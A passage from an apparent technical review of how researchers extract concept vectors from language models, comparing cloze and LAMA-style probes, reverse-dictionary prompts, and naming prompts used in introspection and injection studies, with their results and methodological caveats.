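So the hidden states contain some information about constraint, in addition to whatever they contain about the answer. If the animal prompts are precise and the tool prompts are vague, the two groups may separate partly for this reason. However, the study averaged over the whole sentence, and a last-token state might reflect constraint more or less clearly. The classifier could also have used other wording differences between the two sets of sentences.

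A prompt can narrow the blank to one concept without narrowing it to one word. A description of a long padded seat for several people may split the probability between "sofa" and "couch", which name the same concept. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms better measures how strongly the prompt constrains the concept. Fixed phrases cause the opposite problem. "We'll cross that" makes "bridge" very likely, but only through an idiom about postponing a problem, so the model's hidden state may have little to do with structures over rivers.

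Small models depend more on such familiar word sequences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models with a simple model based on how often sequences of up to five words occur in Wikipedia. The rank correlation with this simple model was 0.57 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. The larger models also matched people's completions better. It is therefore especially important with a small model that the last few words before the gap don't suggest a different answer from the rest of the description.

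The same study shows why a fixed probability threshold is a poor test of constraint. Words that 75% of people gave had a probability of only about 0.25 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so requiring the target to reach 0.5 would reject many prompts that people find easy. A safer rule is that the target must rank first, with a clear lead over the next concept.

### How much the wording matters

Most of the evidence on wording comes from tests of factual knowledge. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a large set of facts turned into cloze prompts, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Its best-known part covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", and kept only facts whose answer is a single token. BERT-base ranked the right answer first for 31.1% of the facts and BERT-large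 for 32.3%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

They pointed out that these figures are lower bounds, because a different template might have brought out facts that theirs missed. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) followed this up with LPAQA, a collection of alternative prompts. They took some from the words between a subject and its object in Wikipedia, and made others by machine-translating a prompt into German and back. Choosing the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of predictions from many prompts raised it to 39.6%.

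For single relations, small changes to a prompt's wording had large effects on accuracy. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about athletes' positions raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. For religion, "who converted to" scored 60 points higher than "is affiliated with the … religion". The biggest gains mostly came from replacing awkward or rare wording with something simpler or more common.

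*AutoPrompt* (2020) searches for prompts that don't have to make sense. The search starts with a subject, a few placeholder tokens and a mask, and repeatedly replaces placeholders with tokens that make the right answers in a training set more likely. With one prompt of seven such tokens per relation, BERT-base reached 43.3% accuracy. The prompts are barely readable. For example, the one for a player's position uses the tokens "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". To keep common answers out of the prompts, the researchers excluded proper nouns and all answers in the training data from the search.

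A prompt may produce the right word more often for reasons that have little to do with the relation being tested. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of prompts for where people worked. BERT-large got 11.0% right with "used to work in" and 40.3% with "was born in". The second prompt expresses the wrong relation, but the places it makes likely happen to match the common answers in the LAMA benchmark.

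Cao and colleagues then built a second set of facts in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. With the handwritten prompts, precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five most common predictions for a relation still covered 52% of the cases, though the five most common correct answers covered only 8%. When they also masked the subject, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", the predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the original predictions in more than half of the relations.

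Masking the subject is just as useful a control for extraction. If a researcher removes the description and keeps only "is called a", the target should become much less likely. If it doesn't, the prompt's ending favours that word anyway, and a correct completion is little evidence that the model used the description. A researcher who picks the wording with the most correct completions should also test it on concepts that weren't used to pick it.

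In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured how often two wordings of a prompt lead a model to the same answer. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations. For example, "originally aired on" and "premiered on" are two wordings of the same relation for television series. They restricted the model's choice to plausible answers for each relation, which makes agreement more likely. When measuring consistency, they also left out relations with several right answers, because a model asked for a country that borders Greece could correctly answer "Albania" to one wording and "Bulgaria" to another.

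BERT-large gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 61.1% of pairs. It got 65.7% of the facts right with at least one template but only 29.5% with every template, so for about 36% of the facts, the wording determined whether it answered correctly. If cloze prompts behave similarly, two good descriptions of MOON can produce hidden states that predict different words, and averaging those states would mix two concepts.

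These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't apply to new ones. Sensitivity to wording can also matter less for an average over many items than for a single answer. Ren and Wang, who studied how earlier mentions of a word affect a model's later responses to it, repeated one of their experiments on Llama 3 with three equivalent instructions and found the same difference between the two model versions they compared. For individual concept vectors, every prompt should be checked for every concept, because a template that works for BREAD may fail for YEAST.

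Sakata and colleagues included such a check. For each model, they kept only the facts it answered correctly in a few-shot multiple-choice format, then used the same prompt template in the main experiments. Using the same template matters because a model that answers one wording correctly may answer another differently.

### Keeping the name out of the prompt

Many LAMA prompts contain their own answer. For "London Jazz Festival is located in", BERT-large gave the correct answer, "London", a probability of about 74%. A model can copy this answer from the prompt without any knowledge of the festival. But copying doesn't always succeed. For "Hamburg Airport is named after", BERT-large ranked "Hess", "Hermann" and "Schmidt" above "Hamburg".

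Names can also give the answer away less directly. *E-BERT* (2019) points out that people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so a model can correctly predict a person's native language from the name alone. The paper introduces LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a version of LAMA without such questions. One filter removes subjects whose names contain the answer. Another removes a subject like the French actor Jean Marais if BERT identifies "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name.

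In a prompt for a concept, the equivalent mistake is to use part of the concept's name, or a word derived from it. "A person who bakes bread is called a" leads to "baker" largely because of the verb, and "a pot for making tea" contains both halves of "teapot". The resulting state may still be good, but the prompt loses its main advantage over a naming prompt. A script can easily search the descriptions for the target's name, its plural, its parts and words with the same stem. Strongly associated words, such as "river" for BRIDGE, have to stay, because a description can't avoid associated words altogether.

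The model can also get the name from text before the description. Ren and Wang tested 15 models, comparing *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, with *instruct* models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Each target word appeared four times in a session, at the ends of different sentences. In base models, the word's log-probability was 2.1 to 4.1 higher at the fourth appearance than at the first, making the word about 8 to 60 times as probable. In instruct models, the increase was 0.6 to 1.9, and it shrank as more sentences separated the appearances.

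In a related task where models classified words as living or nonliving, Ren and Wang also switched off attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word. This sharply reduced the effect of repetition in base models but not in instruct models. So if a session contains a solved prompt for "bridge", a later prompt for BRIDGE may succeed partly by retrieving the word. Running every prompt in a fresh context avoids this.

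A wrong word in the prompt can do similar damage. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) creates *misprimed* prompts by adding an incorrect answer and a question mark, such as "Talk?", before a cloze sentence. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, reports that BERT's accuracy drops steeply when prompts contain irrelevant statements. Describing what a thing is not ("unlike a tunnel, it …") carries the same risk because it names a rival concept.

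### Articles, long names and the last token

A prompt that ends with "a" or "an" reveals whether the next word starts with a vowel sound. After "is called an", "apple" and "umbrella" are possible but "pear" is not. The vectors for APPLE and UMBRELLA may then share a component unrelated to meaning, and mean-centring doesn't remove it because only some of the prompts end in "an". If the prompt leaves out the article, the model will often predict the article instead of the noun. Mass nouns such as "bread" don't take "a" or "an". The ending `The word for this is: "` works for all of these nouns.

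The grammatical number of the predicted word also matters. In LAMA, the prompt "English bulldog is a subclass of" should lead to "dog", but BERT-large gave "dogs" a probability of about 74% and "dog" about 9%. LAMA counts this as an error, but the plural hardly matters when extracting a concept vector, as long as the prompts for the other concepts also lead to plurals.

The check is harder when a concept's name spans several tokens. Jacobs and Grobol found that about half of the responses in a large set of human completions were single tokens for the Pythia models. For the rest, they compared only the first token. In the bee sentence from that set, the model's likely next tokens include "h" and "was", which may begin "hive" and "wasp" but could also begin many other words. Sakata and colleagues instead scored a multi-token name by its least likely token. If its two tokens have probabilities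 of 0.9 and 0.4 (the second given the first), the name gets 0.4. Restricting the study to single-token names, as in LAMA, is simplest, but it excludes many rare and specific concepts.

The last token of a template can make a large difference. In their work on PromptEOL, Jiang and colleagues also tested BERT on the template "This sentence: "[text]" means [MASK]." with and without its full stop. They compared the similarity of the resulting vectors with human judgments of the sentences' similarity in meaning. Removing the full stop lowered the rank correlation from 0.73 to 0.34. Their explanation is that the full stop forces BERT to fit the whole meaning into one word. Without it, BERT may also be predicting the full stop itself.

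A left-to-right model predicts the blank from the preceding text alone, so that text has to make the target concept a likely continuation. PromptEOL ends in a colon and an opening quotation mark to keep the model from predicting punctuation. In most GPT-type vocabularies, the space before a word is part of the word's token, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes the usual token for "bridge" unlikely. After an opening quotation mark, the word appears without a preceding space, and that version may consist of more tokens.

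With a chat model, it's best to put the question in the user's message and the beginning of the answer, up to the blank, in the reply. If the description is in the user's message and the reply is left empty, the last token of the prompt is normally the marker that the chat format uses to open the reply. The state at that token may represent a first word such as "The", "Sure" or "A" instead of the concept's name. *Representation Engineering* contains templates of both kinds. Its happiness template begins the reply with "The happiness of the scenario is", so the rating comes next, while its morality template stops where the reply starts, and the model could open with almost anything.

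### Four prompts for BRIDGE

Suppose that a researcher wants a vector for BRIDGE in the sense of a structure over a river, and starts with four prompts:

1. A structure that carries a road or railway over a river is called a
2. A road can pass under a river through a tunnel or over it on a
3. After lunch they walked down to the river and stopped at the
4. This sentence: "Footbridges and drawbridges let people cross water." means in one word: "

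The first two prompts should lead to "bridge". "Viaduct" also fits the first, but it is rarer and more typical of valleys than of rivers. The second contains TUNNEL, which is a risk, but the contrast between "under" and "over" should make the answer clear.

The third prompt doesn't constrain the blank enough. People stop at the edge, the bank, the water or a café, so the state has to represent all of these. A better prompt rules them out: "The river was too deep to wade and they had no boat, so they walked across on the old stone". The missing word must now name something made of stone that people can cross a river on.

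The fourth prompt contains "bridge" twice, inside longer words. It also makes a plural answer more likely, and "crossing" would be a reasonable summary of the sentence. Replacing the sentence with a description solves all three problems: `This description: "a structure over a river that people use to get to the other side" means in one word: "`

These expectations are only an English speaker's guesses, and the model may complete the prompts differently. The researcher should run all four through the same model that will supply the hidden states, in the same format, each in a fresh context. The model should generate its most likely token at each step until it has finished a word. A prompt passes if that word is "bridge" or "Bridge". Recording the word's probability and the next few candidates is also useful, since a prompt where "bridge" has a narrow lead over "ferry" is much weaker than one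 where it has a narrow lead over "viaduct".

"Bridge" can also mean a card game, part of the nose or the place where a captain commands a ship, but the river in this description makes the intended meaning clear. If a description leaves room for another meaning, the researcher can let the model write another sentence or two and see which meaning fits the continuation.

The four prompts end in an article, the adjective "stone" or a quotation mark, so part of the difference between their last-token states will come from these endings. If every concept has one prompt of each form, and each form ends the same way for all concepts, the researcher can subtract each form's mean from its states before combining them. The scene prompts are the hardest to standardise, because few other concepts fit after "the old stone".

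Prompts that fail the check need rewriting, and if no version works, the concept has to be excluded. Excluded concepts will tend to be rare, abstract or easily confused, so a study should report how many it excluded and from which categories. When comparing models, it should use only the concepts whose prompts every model completes correctly, as Sakata and colleagues did for their four models. Otherwise a weaker model may look better because only its easiest concepts remain.

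## The reverse-dictionary method and its results

The four prompts for BRIDGE end in different tokens, which leaves traces in their last-token states. The *reverse dictionary* avoids this by giving every concept the same ending. An ordinary dictionary leads from a word to its definition, and a reverse dictionary leads from a definition to the word. Xu and colleagues turned this into a cloze prompt in 2024. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, then applied it to larger models and compared the resulting vectors with human judgments and brain activity. (This is the paper with the two descriptions of MOON, which the journal PNAS published under a slightly different title.)

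### The prompt and the state at the arrow

With two demonstrations, a prompt looks like this:

```
dried grape ⇒ raisin
a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele
Earth's natural satellite ⇒
```

Every prompt's last token is an arrow, whatever the concept, and the demonstrations show that a noun comes next, without "a" or "the". The 2025 study took the hidden state at this final arrow in the second-to-last layer, while the 2024 study took it after the last layer.

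Most of the descriptions come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete, nameable objects with a short definition of each. For each N, the researchers did five runs, each time setting aside a random 20% of the concepts, drawing N demonstrations from that set, and testing the model on the rest. The model generated its most likely token at each step until the end of the line, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the object's name or a listed synonym.

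Xu and colleagues tested 67 base models in 2025. About half are snapshots of three models at different points in training, so the number of separate models is closer to 35.

### How often the model names the concept

LLaMA3-70B, the main model in the 2025 study, named 79.51% of the concepts correctly with one demonstration and 89.45% with 24. Adding more hardly helped. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1 70B, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise, from 74.56% to 87.95%. The margin over the five runs was ±4.69 points with one demonstration and only ±0.32 with 24, so accuracy with a single demonstration can depend on which one is chosen.

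The 2025 study also gave LLaMA3-70B harder material, again with 24 demonstrations:

| Descriptions | Correct names |
|---|---|
| Original THINGS definitions | 89.45% |
| New definitions of the same objects, written by GPT-3.5 | 83.00% |
| Original definitions with all their words shuffled | 77.52% |
| 21,402 WordNet concepts, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 71.59% |

Accuracy stays surprisingly high when the words in a definition are shuffled. It falls by only about 12 points, presumably because "guitar", "small", "four" and "strings" suggest a ukulele in any order. The task therefore depends less on combining words into a phrase than it might seem. Some of the drop on WordNet probably comes from words like "have" and "make", which are hard to define precisely.

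To measure how much the demonstrations contribute, Xu and colleagues compared them in 2024 with a plain sentence, in which the description is followed by "can be called as". Averaged over 15 models, accuracy was 25.2 points lower with the plain sentence than with 24 demonstrations. For LLaMA2-13B, it fell from 78.3% to 57.2%. Some of this loss comes from answers that name the right concept but don't match exactly, such as "a ukulele, which comes from Hawaii", because the plain sentence doesn't show that the answer should be one word.

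Demonstrations may also show the model what sort of answer to give, such as an everyday object named at a specific level ("ukulele" rather than "guitar"). Xu and colleagues traced this process in 2026 by corrupting either the demonstrations or the final description in Llama-3.1 70B and restoring the output of one attention head at a time. The heads that mattered for the demonstrations were mostly in layers 17 to 40 of 80, while those that mattered for the final description were mostly in layers 33 to 42, with a few in the last two layers. This fits the patching experiments on other prompts, where the last token receives information about the task before it receives the specific content.

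### Misleading demonstrations

A model could do well on this task by copying patterns from the prompt. To test for this, Xu and colleagues (2025) included the query's own description among the demonstrations, but paired it with a wrong label. The label was a random capital letter, a random string of letters or the name of an unrelated object. For MOON, the prompt might contain "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ K" and later give the same description as the query.

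When this was the only demonstration, LLaMA3-70B copied the label. As the researchers added correct demonstrations of other concepts, it gradually stopped copying and gave the right name. LLaMA3-8B also improved but never returned to its normal accuracy, and it did especially badly with letters and random strings.

The researchers also tried the correct word as the label, so that the prompt contained the answer. Accuracy then fell slightly as they added other concepts, and eventually dropped below its normal level. They conclude that the model infers a concept in relation to the other concepts in the prompt. The main result fits a simpler explanation equally well, in which twenty-three correct pairs establish that the arrow leads from a description to its name, and the model then treats the one odd pair as a mistake. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so it can't show whether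 the hidden state changed from representing the label to representing MOON.

The 2024 study measured how wrong labels affect the vectors. Xu and colleagues paired all 24 descriptions in the demonstrations with wrong words and tested whether the state at the final arrow still showed the object's category. They left out one concept at a time, averaged the vectors of the remaining concepts in each of 18 categories, and assigned the left-out concept to the category with the nearest average. The table compares the results with those of other prompts and token positions, all averaged over the 15 models.

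| Prompt and position of the state | LLaMA2-13B | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 correct demonstrations, at the arrow | 90.4% | 90% | 88–92% |
| No demonstrations, after "can be called as" | 86.2% | 80% | 54–89% |
| 24 demonstrations that repeat a word ("raisin ⇒ raisin"), at the arrow | 87.1% | 75% | 38–87% |
| 24 demonstrations with wrong words, at the arrow | 57.6% | 71% | 39–91% |
| The description, just before the arrow | 75.9% | 69% | 57–76% |
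| The word alone | 70.1% | 58% | 32–71% |

With wrong words in the demonstrations, LLaMA2-13B gave the right name only 0.1% of the time, yet its vectors could still be used to identify the right category for more than half of the objects. The last-token state thus depends heavily on what the model is about to write, but it also keeps some information from the description. For some models, such as Falcon-RW-7B, the vectors were about as good with wrong words as with right ones.

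With correct demonstrations, even the smallest Pythia model in the study (1.4 billion parameters) reached 88.0% accuracy on categories, but it named only 46.5% of the objects correctly. High category accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the specific concept, because the definition can reveal the category. For example, a definition that calls something a small guitar implies that it is a musical instrument.

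The repeated-word prompt is a useful comparison because it leads to the same next word as the reverse dictionary. If the vectors encoded only that word, both prompts should sort the objects equally well, but the reverse dictionary did better in every model, though by only about three points in LLaMA2-13B. Classifiers trained separately for each of 257 features, such as whether something lives under water, scored 96.6% on that model's reverse-dictionary vectors and 96.7% on its repeated-word vectors, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Both sets contain the information about features, but that information affects distances between concepts more in the reverse-dictionary set.

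### A stable arrangement of concepts

Xu and colleagues tested in 2025 whether the arrangement of the concepts depends on the demonstrations that come before them. They used RSA to compare LLaMA3-70B's vectors across different sets of demonstrations, with 120 demonstrations as the reference, and checked the result with a second similarity measure and a *parallelism score*. To compute the parallelism score, they took the offset from one concept to another, such as from BREAD to MOON, under two sets of demonstrations, calculated the cosine between the two offsets, and averaged it over all pairs of concepts.

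| Agreement with the 120-demonstration vectors | 1 demonstration | 24 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, with rank correlation as the similarity of two vectors | 0.800 | 0.970 |
| RSA, with cosine similarity | 0.759 | 0.962 |
| Parallelism score | 0.840 | 0.974 |

All three measures rise up to 24 demonstrations and then level off, as accuracy does. The main RSA measure had a correlation of 0.976 with accuracy across numbers of demonstrations, but this adds little, because any two quantities that both rise with the number of demonstrations will be strongly correlated.

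Models with more than 70% accuracy at naming concepts also arranged them in similar ways, while models below 50% each arranged them differently. The better a model was at naming concepts, the more its arrangement resembled LLaMA3-70B's (a correlation of 0.870). Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also scored higher on multiple-choice tests of reasoning and understanding. Larger models with more training data tend to do better on all of these measures, so the correlations don't show that the arrangement itself improves reasoning.

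### How independent of context the structure is

The 2025 paper describes this arrangement as "context-independent", but the RSA tests changed only the demonstrations. Each object's definition, the arrow, the layer and the model stayed the same. The two states compared for MOON came from prompts with identical last lines, so some of the agreement may come from the wording of that line.

The choice of layer could also raise the agreement. A state in the second-to-last layer is only one layer away from producing the next token, so if the model answers "moon" under both sets of demonstrations, the two states will be similar at least in whatever makes that token likely. This could be one reason agreement and accuracy rise together. The comparison with repeated words suggests that the next word isn't the whole explanation, but it used different models and tested categories rather than agreement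 between contexts.

A stricter test would compare the hidden states that different definitions of the same object produce. The GPT-3.5 definitions were suitable for this, since the researchers had asked for wordings that differ from each other and don't contain the object's name. But the paper and its supplement report only how often the model gave the right name for them (83.00%). The 2024 study also used other definitions, from WordNet and from human writers, and again scored only the answers. So neither study shows that "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object" lead to similar vectors, though they make it likely that both can lead to the word "moon".

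The missing test would be simple to run. A researcher could extract one set of vectors with the THINGS definitions and another with the GPT-3.5 definitions, using the same demonstrations, and compare the sets with RSA. The researcher could also check whether each concept's nearest vector in the other set belongs to the same concept, because RSA measures the whole arrangement and its score can be high even if MOON and PLANET are often confused.

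Nor do these measures show whether the vectors themselves stay in the same place. Suppose that a new set of demonstrations adds the same vector s to the state of every concept. The offset between two concepts doesn't change:

(MOON + s) − (BREAD + s) = MOON − BREAD

The parallelism score is then exactly 1, however large s is. RSA with Euclidean distances would also miss the shift completely. With cosine similarity or rank correlation, as in this study, a shift changes the similarities. But RSA compares only which pairs are more similar than others, so it can miss a shift that leaves this order mostly unchanged.

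In the invented example from earlier, MOON was (11, 10) and BREAD was (9, 10). If new demonstrations add (5, −3) to both, they become (16, 7) and (14, 7), which are still 2 units apart. But the new MOON is 5.8 units from the old MOON, so the old MOON is closer to the old BREAD than to the new MOON. Vectors from different sets of demonstrations should therefore not be compared without correction. The easiest solution is to use the same demonstrations for all concepts. Subtracting the mean of each set's vectors also removes a shared shift.

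The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's wording suggests. In LLaMA3-70B, once a prompt contains about 24 demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations has little effect on how the concepts are arranged relative to each other. The paper also reports that a prompt about a particular feature, such as size, leads to a "context-dependent reorganization" of the concepts, so it doesn't claim that the arrangement is the same for every task.

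### Comparison with human judgments

Xu and colleagues compared LLaMA3-70B's vectors with several kinds of human data. Their baselines were *word embeddings*, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the texts it occurs in, and *sense vectors*, which assign a separate vector to each meaning of a word.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Baselines | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (SimLex-999) | 0.776 | BERT 0.581, word embeddings 0.464 | – |
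| Odd one out of three objects | 52.41% | see below | 67.67% |
| Category of an object | 90.64% | sense vectors 85.13%, FastText 77.86% | – |
| Feature ratings (median correlation) | 0.817 | GloVe lower for most ratings | 0.954 |

In SimLex-999, people rated how similar two things are, not how closely they are associated. "Coffee" and "cup" are strongly associated, but coffee isn't much like a cup. Word embeddings are known to mix up the two, because associated words occur in the same texts. On MTurk-771, which measures relatedness in general, the model's vectors scored 0.755 and FastText word embeddings scored 0.753. So the vectors from the reverse dictionary were better only at distinguishing similarity from association. Scores also depended on the measure used to compare vectors. With 48 demonstrations, rank correlation gave 0.771 on SimLex-999 and cosine similarity gave 0.705.

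In the odd-one-out test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the one that fitted least. The researchers predicted each choice by finding the two objects with the most similar vectors and picking the third. These predictions were right 52.41% of the time, a little over halfway from chance (33.3%) to the 67.67% that human consistency allows. An earlier version of the paper reported 63.20%, compared with 48.10% for word embeddings. If that baseline still applies, the advantage over word embeddings has shrunk from about 15 points to 4.

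The model's vectors failed most often when people had relied on colour, followed by texture and shape. This is understandable, since the people saw pictures while the model received only short definitions, which rarely mention colour. The vectors were much better at capturing broader properties, such as whether something is an animal, is food or is used for transport.

The category test worked as in the 2024 study, with 962 concepts in 23 categories. Here too, the definitions can reveal a concept's category, and the word embeddings did not have access to them. Some of the 13-point advantage over FastText may therefore come from the definitions in the prompts rather than from better concept representations in the model.

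The feature ratings came from a different kind of prompt. For each of 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the size of animals, the prompt gave the two most extreme examples and asked for the rating of another member of the category. For animal size, the researchers subtracted the vector for the smallest animal from the vector for the largest, and used each animal's position along this direction as its predicted size. The predictions correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 in 48 of the 52 combinations. Leaving out the two extreme examples lowered the median correlation only from 0.817 to 0.795.

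These results show that the model contains a lot of information about objects, but not that the reverse-dictionary vectors contain it in the same form. The rating prompt, like the honesty prompt discussed earlier, is better suited to finding a scale than to representing a concept.

### Comparison with brain activity

Three people looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Xu and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the activity at each point in the brain from LLaMA3-70B's vector for the object, and tested it on objects it hadn't been trained on. The predictions worked in many parts of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places.

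Much of this could come from simple information, such as whether an object is alive, that other vectors contain as well. The researchers therefore measured what each set of vectors contributes beyond another set:

unique share of A = variance explained by A and B together − variance explained by B alone

They first reduced the model's vectors to the same number of dimensions as the set they were compared with. FastText explained little variance beyond what the model's vectors explained, and the model's vectors had a considerably larger unique share. A set of 66 dimensions derived from millions of human odd-one-out choices shared much of its explained variance with the model's vectors, but it also predicted additional activity in early visual areas, which process details of the image. In this comparison, the unique share of the model's vectors was small and mostly in higher areas.

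This agrees with the odd-one-out errors, since both tests point to missing visual detail. Successful linear prediction means the vectors and the brain activity contain some of the same information about the objects, but the brain could still represent that information very differently.

### Whether the model uses these representations

Xu and colleagues (2025) caution that language models work one token at a time and don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. A model might form well-organized concept representations at the arrow of a reverse-dictionary prompt but rely on something else in the middle of a story.

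Xu and colleagues tested part of this in 2026 by changing hidden states in Llama-3.1 70B during the task. They first looked for directions along which the concepts had the same arrangement in all layers from 38 to 79. They found about 1,180 such directions, out of the 8,192 dimensions of a hidden state, and call them the conceptual subspace. They then intervened on this part of the last-token state in three ways:

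- **Restoring it.** They replaced the final description with a wrong one, which made the right word unlikely. At layer 42, copying in just this part of the state from the correct run recovered 98% of the lost log-probability.
- **Removing it.** At the most sensitive layers, this lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, which cuts its probability to about a third or less. The model could still give some right answers, so it must also have other sources of information.
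- **Moving it between contexts.** They took the offset between two concepts under one set of demonstrations and added it under another set, after learning on other concepts how to align the two subspaces. This shifted the prediction towards the new concept almost as well as an offset from the same set.

The effects were much larger with the conceptual subspace than with the same number of random directions. Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, though, because a random set of 1,180 contains on average only about 14% of a state's variance, while the method favours directions in which the states vary a lot. Other high-variance directions might also have done better than random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model tested, random directions often worked at least as well as the conceptual subspace.

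In the large model, the state at the arrow affects the answer, and the relations between concepts carry over to new demonstrations. But the follow-up again varied only the demonstrations when it moved offsets between contexts, so it doesn't show that two differently worded descriptions of MOON produce the same representation. Its other tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, also used lists of solved examples, so the caveat about ordinary writing still applies.

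## Prompts that name the concept instead of withholding it

Xu and colleagues could run the reverse dictionary on 1,854 objects because a database supplied a definition of each. A naming prompt needs only the word, so a researcher can turn a list of 5,000 nouns into prompts in seconds. But the vector may then reflect properties of the word, such as how common it is, how many tokens it has, or whether it is plural, more than the concept.

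### How researchers build the vectors

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the hidden states of Claude models up to Opus 4.1 and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. To get a vector for BREAD, Lindsey ran the prompt "Tell me about bread", took the hidden state at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the mean hidden state from the same prompt with other words. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Subtraction also works for properties that no single word names well. To get a vector for text in capitals, Lindsey subtracted the hidden state for a control prompt from the hidden state for a prompt in capitals.

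In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Here is a word: bread" with the open model OLMo 3. They averaged the hidden states over the word's own tokens, subtracted the same average over 99 other words, and scaled the result to length 1. The fixed length lets them set injection strength separately, as a multiple of a hidden state's typical length.

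*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) and *From Associations to Activations* compare ways of extracting word vectors. Both use the question "What is the meaning of the word bread?" and, as an alternative, 50 sentences containing the word, taken from a web corpus.

| Prompt | Where the hidden state comes from | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about {word}" | last token before the reply | Lindsey |
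| "Here is a word: {word}" | average over the word's tokens | Rubin and colleagues |
| "What is the meaning of the word {word}?" | average over the word's tokens | Tikhomirova and Wulff; *From Associations to Activations* |
| 50 web sentences containing the word | average over the word's tokens, then over the sentences | Tikhomirova and Wulff; *From Associations to Activations* |
| the word alone | average over the word's tokens | Tikhomirova and Wulff |

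The position at which the state is read matters as much as the wording. Attention in a GPT-type model can't draw on later tokens, so the state at "bread" in "What is the meaning of the word bread?" is the same with or without the question mark. The model doesn't have to start answering until the last token before its reply. Lindsey's recipe reads the state at that token and resembles a cloze prompt in that attention has to carry the information about bread to a token with no meaning of its own. However, the next token is probably the beginning of an explanation, such as "Bread" or "The", so the state also has to carry information for producing that explanation.

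### What else the vectors contain

Subtracting the mean removes only what all the words have in common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied Lindsey's recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B and found that the direction along which the vectors differ most accounted for 18.4% of their variance. This direction nearly coincided (a cosine of 0.97) with the difference between concepts whose injection the model often detected and those it mostly missed. Under the logit lens, one end of that difference corresponded to "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous", so it may reflect something like the model's confidence.

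The prompt itself is a likely source of misleading similarities between concepts. "Tell me about orchids" leads to a factual answer, while "Tell me about justice" leaves open what the answer should cover. If the vectors reflect this difference, two unrelated concepts can appear similar because the model would write about them with similar confidence.

An injection can succeed whether the vector stands for a concept or only for a word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer can easily make a model write "bread". A vector for the word alone would have this effect too. A model can detect an injection even when the vector stands for neither a concept nor a word. Rubin and colleagues altered the hidden states of one sentence out of nine and had the model say which one. In their best setting, the released base version of OLMo 3 32B chose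 the right sentence in 89.6% of trials, and half of the trials used random directions that stand for no concept.

### Two comparisons with different winners

Gurnee and Tegmark compared extraction prompts in 2023 while studying how models represent places and times. Both 2026 comparisons cite their work.

Tikhomirova and Wulff tested how well hidden states predict 58 features of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. They used five encoders, which, like BERT, use the text on both sides of a word, and five GPT-type models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. For each feature, layer and kind of context, they trained a linear regression on some words and tested it on others. They then repeated this with the feature values shuffled among the words and subtracted that score from the original, so that the result would reflect the feature itself.

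Adding context, through either the meaning question or the web sentences, raised the median score by 0.112 over the word alone, and the gain appeared for all 58 features. The score is based on the share of variance that the regression explains. Averaged sentences consistently did better than the meaning question. The final layer never gave the highest score for any combination of model and feature, and in the GPT-type models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network.

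A high score on this test isn't always desirable in a concept vector. At least 22 of the 58 features describe the word itself, either how often it occurs or how quickly and accurately people recognise or pronounce it. "Sofa" and "couch" differ on these features even though they name the same concept, so an ideal concept vector should predict them poorly.

*From Associations to Activations* compared the vectors with the models' own behaviour, using 5,000 nouns and eight instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each forced-choice trial, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun needed 313 trials to cover all the others. Two nouns counted as similar if the model made similar choices for them. The paper used RSA to compare these similarities with the cosine similarities between the mean-centred hidden states.

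Here the averaged sentences did worse than the meaning question, with a mean correlation with the forced-choice similarities of 0.35 against 0.43. The averaged sentences matched best at about 72% of the models' depth and the meaning question at about 30%. In a 32-layer model, those depths are about layer 23 and layer 10, so a comparison at a single fixed layer could favour either one.

Both results can hold because a regression and a cosine use a vector differently. A regression can give a large weight to the directions that predict a feature and almost none to the rest. A cosine counts every direction in proportion to how much the vectors vary along it. Suppose that the centred vectors have two numbers, where the first reflects whether something is edible and the second reflects the kind of website that mentions it:

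| Word | Vector | Same vector with less website information |
|---|---|---|
| bread | (1, 3) | (1, 0.3) |
| cake | (1, −3) | (1, −0.3) |
| planet | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
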